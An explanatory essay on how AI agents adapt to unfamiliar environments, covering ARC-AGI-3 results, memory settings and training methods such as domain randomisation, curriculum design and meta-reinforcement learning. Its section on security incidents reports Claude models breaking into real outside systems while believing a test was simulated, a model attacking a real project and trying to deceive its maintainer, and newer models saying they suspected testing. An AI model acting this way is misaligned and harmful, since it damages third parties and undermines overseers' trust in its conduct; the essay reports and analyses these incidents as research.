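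Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 tended to consider more theories but had trouble committing to any. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on to compare the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. More exploration might have helped Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.5 had already found the right idea and needed to test it and keep it.

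### What Astra did differently

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned each game into a compact set of symbols. Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how long each moving part was, which control changed it and what to do next. One plan was to extend one part to a length of 3, retract another to 2, then shorten the first to 1. Opus 4.7 had seen what a control did but failed to use it in a plan.

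Astra also learned quickly. With its reasoning preserved and at maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games.

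The benchmark counts moves, not thinking, so an efficient run can still be expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra adapted efficiently, but this depended on a lot of computing power.

In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. It built a small set of programs for each game, such as board readers, route planners and models of the rules. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols. Another program compared predictions with what happened. This directly addresses the problem of false rules that trapped Opus 4.7, since a wrong rule will eventually produce a wrong prediction.

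*Algebraic World Model* (2026) presents an agent, running on Claude Opus 5, that makes this kind of revision explicit. It recorded 742 executable concepts across the 25 public games and withdrew 143 of them as it revised its models. It then cleared the games in 7,448 actions, 43% of the human baseline. However, it had already played 22 of the games in earlier sessions, which this total excludes. The 43% figure therefore mostly measures task efficiency in games the agent already knew, while Astra's result includes its exploration.

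### Why memory settings matter so much

OpenAI investigated the standard setup because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% despite having solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The researchers found that the setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its recent moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part.

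OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and replaced the deletion of older history with compaction, which summarises that history when the context fills up. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the improvement came entirely from changing what stayed in its context.

The new settings may have helped because they gave the model more information and because they matched the conditions in which OpenAI had trained it. The standard setup partly changes the interface the model was trained with, as renaming an agent's tools would. OpenAI emphasises the lost information, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

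Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that memory can replace a lot of repeated thinking.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra did almost as well with no extra reasoning effort as with the maximum. In the standard setup, more effort usually helped a great deal, presumably because the model had to rebuild its understanding before each move, though the low setting scored worse than no extra effort. This may be because a model with private reasoning turned off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard setup keeps. That would fit the rest of the table, but ARC Prize doesn't report testing it.

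ARC Prize still defends its standard setup as a fair way to compare models from different companies. The setup supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a model can do well under these conditions. A low score in this setup could mean that an agent can't learn the game, or that it learns but keeps poor notes. Better memory software can fix only the second problem.

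Other software around a model can matter just as much. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a memory and an executable model of each game, and required it to make a prediction with every batch of actions. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 85.1%. NVIDIA (2026) reports that another of its agent systems raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

But ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on public games as evidence of general ability, because developers can study those games while building their software. It had earlier hired researchers to build such software around three public games, then tested it on the others. With one version, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game and stayed at 0% in another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains on games the designers have seen don't carry over to unseen ones. But neither game was among the three the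 software was built around, so the example suggests the gains carry over unevenly. Astra's 99.9% is stronger evidence than any of these public scores, because it came from private games and general-purpose memory settings.

### A compressed model that learned from its notes

ARC Prize also ran a competition for open systems that work without internet access on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won first prize at the mid-year milestone with a small open model that played by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026). It also won the final competition, with 72.56%.

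*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. To fit the model on the card, Frieder removed some of its specialised sub-networks, stored the others at three bits per weight and trained the compressed model to recover lost quality.

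The system doesn't update its weights on the test games. It tests each idea about the rules with a few moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files that remain available when its context fills up. Recording the rejected ideas should help it avoid repeating its mistakes.

This is good evidence that an agent can adapt well without changing its weights, even after heavy compression. Quantisation can be most damaging in unfamiliar conditions, so a strong result in unfamiliar games is encouraging, but the score doesn't show how much better the full-sized model would have done. One of Frieder's submissions switched after six hours to weights trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, so part of the preparation may have been specific to this kind of task. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

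### What a perfect score leaves out

An ARC-AGI-3 game is a forgiving environment to learn in. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so one careful test can settle a question that would take many tries in a noisy environment. The game doesn't change while the agent thinks, many mistakes waste only a few moves, and the game signals when the agent has finished a level. Under conditions like these, a fast learner should beat a cautious agent that doesn't learn.

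ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are narrow, have fixed goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

Professional work often lacks these advantages. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and required the models to gather context and use tools. The two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65% when graded against the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

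*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November, in which none of six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

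Epoch measured the quality of finished work, not how quickly an agent learned something new, so its results are compatible with the game scores. A model could miss Epoch's standard through poor judgement on a familiar kind of task. But two of the weaknesses would also make adaptation harder. An agent that relies on its first attempt is unlikely to discover its mistakes, and one that prefers its own work to something better will have trouble correcting itself without outside feedback. The game provides that feedback in ARC-AGI-3, but a model writing a research plan may get none and treat a weak plan as finished.

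Hong and colleagues give further reasons why benchmark scores can overstate practical usefulness. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically for the benchmarks.

### When the simulation was real

Some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened when agents accidentally moved from simulated to real environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

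The models' technical skills carried over to the real systems. The main difference was that their actions could affect people outside the test. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

An agent with a false theory in ARC-AGI-3 usually stops making progress eventually, which gives it a reason to revise the theory. The models could still make progress on their tasks while wrongly believing that the systems were simulated, so their success gave them no sign of the mistake. To notice it, they would have had to take other evidence seriously, even though that evidence conflicted with their instructions and could have meant abandoning the task.

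Failing to recognise the change may not be the whole explanation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, examines a separate test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The institute says no harm resulted. In replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected with the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

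The model could therefore often recognise the harm when asked, but this didn't reliably affect what it did during the task. It may also have disbelieved the statement that the target was real, since testers can invent such details. Either way, correct information about its surroundings may not be enough to change an agent's behaviour.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone isn't enough to tell whether their restraint would carry over to real work or depends partly on suspecting a test.

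### What released models can't show about training

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings. Its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra also did far better than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well agents learn unfamiliar games.

This shows that a very capable, efficient agent isn't necessarily bad at adapting. But it doesn't show that training for efficiency is harmless, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training runs and many other things may have changed between the two models. If rewarding speed had lowered Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 10 points and all the other changes had raised it by 65, its score in the standard setup would still have risen from 7.8% to about 63%, which is almost exactly what happened.

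The scores also don't measure how unfamiliar the games were. Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer could still train it on thousands of invented games in the same format. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. While solving a puzzle from one of them, a Gemini 3 model used the benchmark's colour numbering, although nobody had given it that numbering or mentioned the benchmark. If developers trained newer models on imitation ARC-AGI-3 games, the private games would be more like Procgen's test levels, with new content in a familiar format.

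The cause of the security incidents is similarly unclear. An agent trained only in simulations never gains anything by checking whether its surroundings are real, so training could have taught it to ignore signs that they are, just as a robot might stop checking a corridor that is always clear. But rewards for completing tasks might have encouraged the recklessness, or the models might have relied too heavily on what the testers told them. Outsiders can't tell from the models' behaviour alone how much each of these factors contributed.

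## Which training methods make agents adapt better, and what do they cost?

Smaller experiments can keep most of the training the same and change only the simulator's physics, the choice of levels or the behaviour that earns reward, which comparisons between released models can't do.

### Averages and worst cases

Domain randomisation changes a simulator's settings at random between episodes. The robot may be heavier in one episode and the floor slipperier in the next. If ξ stands for the settings and ρ for the distribution they come from, training maximises

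$$J_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\left[J(\pi;\xi)\right]$$

where J(π; ξ) is the policy's expected return under settings ξ. This is the usual training objective with a deliberately wider range of contexts. Robust training instead maximises the return in the worst case,

$$J_{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}J(\pi;p)$$

where 𝒫 is a set of possible dynamics.

The two objectives can favour different policies. Suppose a delivery robot can walk in three ways, and half of its training episodes have a slippery floor. It could also give up one point to test the floor, then walk fast if it's dry and carefully if it's slippery.

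| Policy | Dry floor | Slippery floor | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Careful | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Test first | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |

Training only on dry floors produces the fast walk. If the robot can't test the floor, domain randomisation favours the moderate walk, which scores 2 points less than the fast one on dry floors, and worst-case training favours the careful walk, which scores 5 points less. If the robot can test the floor, domain randomisation favours testing, but worst-case training still favours the careful walk, because testing on a slippery floor loses a point and gains nothing.

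The choice of ρ matters as much as the choice of objective. If only one training episode in ten has a slippery floor, the fast walk again has the best average, at 9 points, so the agent learns the same walk as it would without randomisation.

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) limits the adversary to avoid making the agent too cautious. Planning for the worst of 100 sampled outcomes treats something with a 1% chance as certain. The paper's method gives extra weight to bad outcomes and difficult simulator settings, but limits how far the weights can move from the original probabilities. In the example, if the adversary could raise the chance of a slippery floor only from 50% to 70%, the moderate walk would average 5.2, still more than the careful walk's 5. The paper reports that its method handled unfamiliar dynamics better than earlier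 robust methods and still performed well in the training conditions.

### How much to vary the simulator

Some randomisation can be essential. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without it fell over immediately on the real robot, which vibrated strongly. That policy was also slower in one set of simulated runs, even with no random disturbances, averaging 2.41 metres per second compared with 2.58 and 2.74 for two policies trained with randomisation.

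Too much variation in training can make a robot less precise. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges of randomisation for a walking robot. The robot's error in following a target forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the real robot's important dynamics first, then randomising only what remains uncertain.

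Training in varied conditions sometimes barely reduces performance in normal ones. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a safety system had to override a pendulum controller about 30% of the time when the pendulum was 30% lighter than usual. After the controller was trained with varied masses, the safety system never had to override it, and the controller still performed about as well at the normal mass. The same approach barely helped a simulated quadrotor that was already robust.

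Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best algorithm depends on how much the simulator varies, in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They compared PPO, the planning agent TD-MPC2 and SAC, a maximum-entropy method that learns from stored experience. They trained each one without randomisation and with simulator settings randomised over four increasingly wide ranges. The narrowest range varied body mass by up to 15% either way, and the widest varied it from half to 1.8 times the normal value. Damping, friction, motor strength and limb length varied too.

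All three algorithms could benefit from randomisation, and none benefited consistently more than the others. TD-MPC2's result is weak evidence against the idea that planners are especially hard to train for varied physics. The two widest ranges of physics didn't consistently beat narrower ones across tasks, even though they covered test conditions that the narrowest range did not. In one task, spinning an object with a robotic finger, the narrowest range worked well even under those conditions. The researchers think a wider range makes learning harder and leaves less practice with each kind of physics.

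The ranking of the methods depended on how researchers measured training. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer interactions with the simulator, but PPO often reached a good policy in less time. PPO ran 2,048 simulations in parallel, while the other two used their standard setups with one, so its speed advantage may come largely from the setup. The transfer results use only the best training run for each configuration, which could hide differences in reliability. An engineer with a fast simulator might choose PPO, while one collecting experience on a real robot would care more about the number of interactions.

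Randomisation also helps language-model agents adapt. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced the roughly 4,000 clean examples used to train a three-billion-parameter tool-using model with altered ones, which had changes such as typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. The model trained on altered examples scored 64.3% on clean tasks, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on clean examples. When a tool returned an error such as a timeout, which neither model had trained on, it also recovered about 27% of the accuracy that the clean-trained model lost. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it had learned to keep trying.

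The reinforcement learning used the same settings and about as much data, so the main extra work was creating the altered examples. But each accuracy figure has a 6.5-point margin of error, so a loss of a few points on clean tasks could have gone unnoticed.

### Choosing which levels to practise

Domain randomisation usually picks settings without regard to what the agent can already do. In environment design, a "teacher" program chooses or creates levels that should be useful to the agent at its current stage. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomisation as the special case in which the teacher assigns every level the same value. The teacher can instead favour levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own, or score each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A level the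 agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores zero.

In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) first studied how choosing among existing levels affects generalisation. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. When the agents practised all levels equally, a simple classifier could identify the current level from an agent's internal signals with 49% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing. An agent that recognises its level can replay a routine it has memorised for that level.

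The researchers then had the agent practise more on levels where it predicted its own return poorly. Perfect predictions often require recognising the level, so the agent practised less on levels it had started to memorise. The table gives average scores across the games, scaled so that practising equally on all levels scores 100 on new levels.

| How levels were chosen | Level identified | Training levels | New levels |
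|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 49% | 153 | 100 |
| Poor predictions of return | 35% | 170 | 130 |
| Hard for the classifier to identify | 19% | 113 | 97 |

Favouring levels where the agent made poor predictions improved its scores on both training and new levels, with the same 25 million steps of training. Favouring levels that were hard to identify gave the smallest gap between the two scores, mainly by making the agent worse at the training levels.

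Choosing levels changes the training distribution, which can hurt. In the game Miner, favouring poor predictions lowered the training score from 12.6 to 11.3 without clearly improving the score on new levels. Garcin and colleagues measure this effect with

$$\text{ShiftGap}(\pi)=\sum_i P(i)\,V_i^{\pi}-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i\in L}V_i^{\pi}$$

where P(i) is the chance of practising level i, V_i^π is the policy's expected return there, and L is the original set of levels. A large positive value means the agent does well on the levels the teacher chooses and worse on those it was meant to master.

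The danger is greater when the teacher also generates new levels. In a second experiment, agents searched mazes for a goal while seeing only their immediate surroundings. Green moss was more common near the goal and lava far from it, so a good agent would follow the moss. The researchers started with 512 such mazes. A teacher that did not account for this pattern could generate mazes in which moss was useless or misleading.

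DRED (data-regularised environment design) trains a generator on the original mazes. The generator blends pairs of them into new mazes that tend to keep the pattern. The agent practises mostly on the originals at first, then increasingly on generated mazes. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved by agents trained in different ways. The unusual mazes had less moss, and half of them also had more lava.

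| Source of training mazes | Original mazes | New mazes | Unusual mazes | Mazes nine times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, chosen equally | 99 | 77 | 40 | 13 |
| Originals, favouring poor predictions | 100 | 79 | 45 | 10 |
| Random generation | 48 | 49 | 46 | 16 |
| Edited mazes (ACCEL) | 34 | 36 | 31 | 6 |
| Originals and edits, without phasing in | 66 | 57 | 41 | 13 |
| Originals and edits, phased in | 98 | 89 | 80 | 34 |
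| DRED | 100 | 95 | 87 | 46 |

ACCEL, an earlier method that edits mazes the agent finds useful to practise, had a generalisation gap close to zero. But its agents scored about 0.93 out of 1 on the mazes the method chose and only 0.27 on the originals, a ShiftGap of 0.66. They had learned to solve a different kind of maze from the one intended. Changing only the timing, by phasing in the edited mazes, raised success on new mazes from 57% to 89%.

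Agents trained with DRED solved 18 percentage points more of the new mazes than agents given equal practice on the original mazes, with no measurable loss on the originals. The generator took about 25 minutes to train on a laptop with a graphics processor, although the researchers tried up to 100 configurations. DRED also has to run the agent on each candidate maze to score the maze, and the agent doesn't learn from those runs. The main limitation of DRED is that it needs examples of the environments the agent will face. If moss grew near the goal in the original mazes but far from it in a new building, practising on more mazes like the originals could make the agent follow the moss even more reliably.

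### Rewarding improvement

The methods so far mostly prepare an agent to do well from the start, whereas meta-reinforcement learning trains it to improve over several attempts at the same unfamiliar task. The agent keeps its memory between attempts and receives reward for all of them. Its memory resets only when the task changes, so it benefits from finding out how each new task works.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) showed that this could work on a very large scale. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion possible ones in a simulated 3D world. Many had hidden rules, such as which two objects would combine into a third. The agent had one to six attempts at each task, and a teacher selected tasks at the edge of the agent's abilities.

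Further attempts improved the agent's score on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks, with no change to its weights. On its first attempt, it did as well as an agent trained only on single attempts. On 30 tasks designed by people, it improved about as quickly as human players did. However, it failed a task that required using one object to move another, which was extremely rare in training. Training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised AI chips, including a week to train a smaller agent that it learned from at first.

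Language models can start from much broader knowledge, so recent versions need far less training. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a four-billion-parameter model with a method called LaMer. After each failed attempt, the model writes a reflection and tries again, up to three attempts. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the returns from the attempts, the first attempt receives credit for

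$$G_1=g_1+\gamma g_2+\gamma^2 g_3$$

with γ set to 0.6. Suppose an immediate guess works 30% of the time, while spending the first attempt on exploration makes the second certain to succeed. With a reward of 1 for success, guessing each time earns about 0.48 on average and exploring earns 0.6. If only the first attempt counted, guessing would earn 0.3 and exploring nothing.

The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method tested. It shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts.

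| Environment | Ordinary, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt but much better overall. DeepMind's agent did not do worse on the first attempt, perhaps because its training included tasks with only one attempt and it was always given the number of attempts. An agent trained this way could explore when it had more attempts left and go straight for the reward when it didn't.

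LaMer also did better on new kinds of task. An agent trained with LaMer on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld completed 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training. For tasks that involved moving two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. LaMer also did better on all four kinds of chore used in training. Both methods used the same number of attempts, but training with LaMer took about twice as long because each attempt could start only after the previous one had finished.

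These chores were new tasks in a familiar kind of environment. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of a method called ORBIT in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on five games, including Hangman and Blackjack, then tested it on two others. They also trained a comparison model on the same games, but rewarded it for single attempts. The table shows success on the third attempt.

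| Unseen game | Before training | Single-attempt training | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Single-attempt training slightly reduced success at Mastermind, a code-breaking game, while ORBIT more than doubled it. Both models had practised the same games, so the choice of games can't explain the difference. After a failed first attempt, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.7 new states on its second, compared with 4.1 for the single-attempt model. It explored only slightly more, so it was probably also better at using what it found.

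The researchers deliberately left out results on the training games, where success usually reaches its ceiling quickly, so the experiment doesn't show whether ORBIT reduced performance on those games. It also doesn't compare the two methods' training times.

### Trade-off or room for improvement?

If a method improves performance in both the training environments and new ones with the same amount of experience, the earlier agent could have improved in one without getting worse in the other. Practising levels where the agent's predictions were poor did this across Procgen as a whole, and LaMer did it in ALFWorld. DRED improved performance on new mazes with no measurable loss on the original ones, which also suggests that the ordinary agents had room to improve.

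Most of these results come from the methods' developers, so the gains may look easier to get than they are. Hamed and colleagues, who weren't promoting a new method, found that the benefits of randomisation varied by task and algorithm. Still, agents repeatedly adapted better without a matching loss in training performance, so poor adaptation is unlikely to be an unavoidable result of doing well in training.

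An agent still faces a trade-off when it must act before it knows which environment it is in, like the robot that can't test the floor. Finding out first can also hurt initial performance, as LaMer's lower first-attempt scores show. Training time is limited too, so an agent practising on thousands of kinds of floor has less time for each one. Doubling the training time may be too expensive, even if it would improve performance on all of them.
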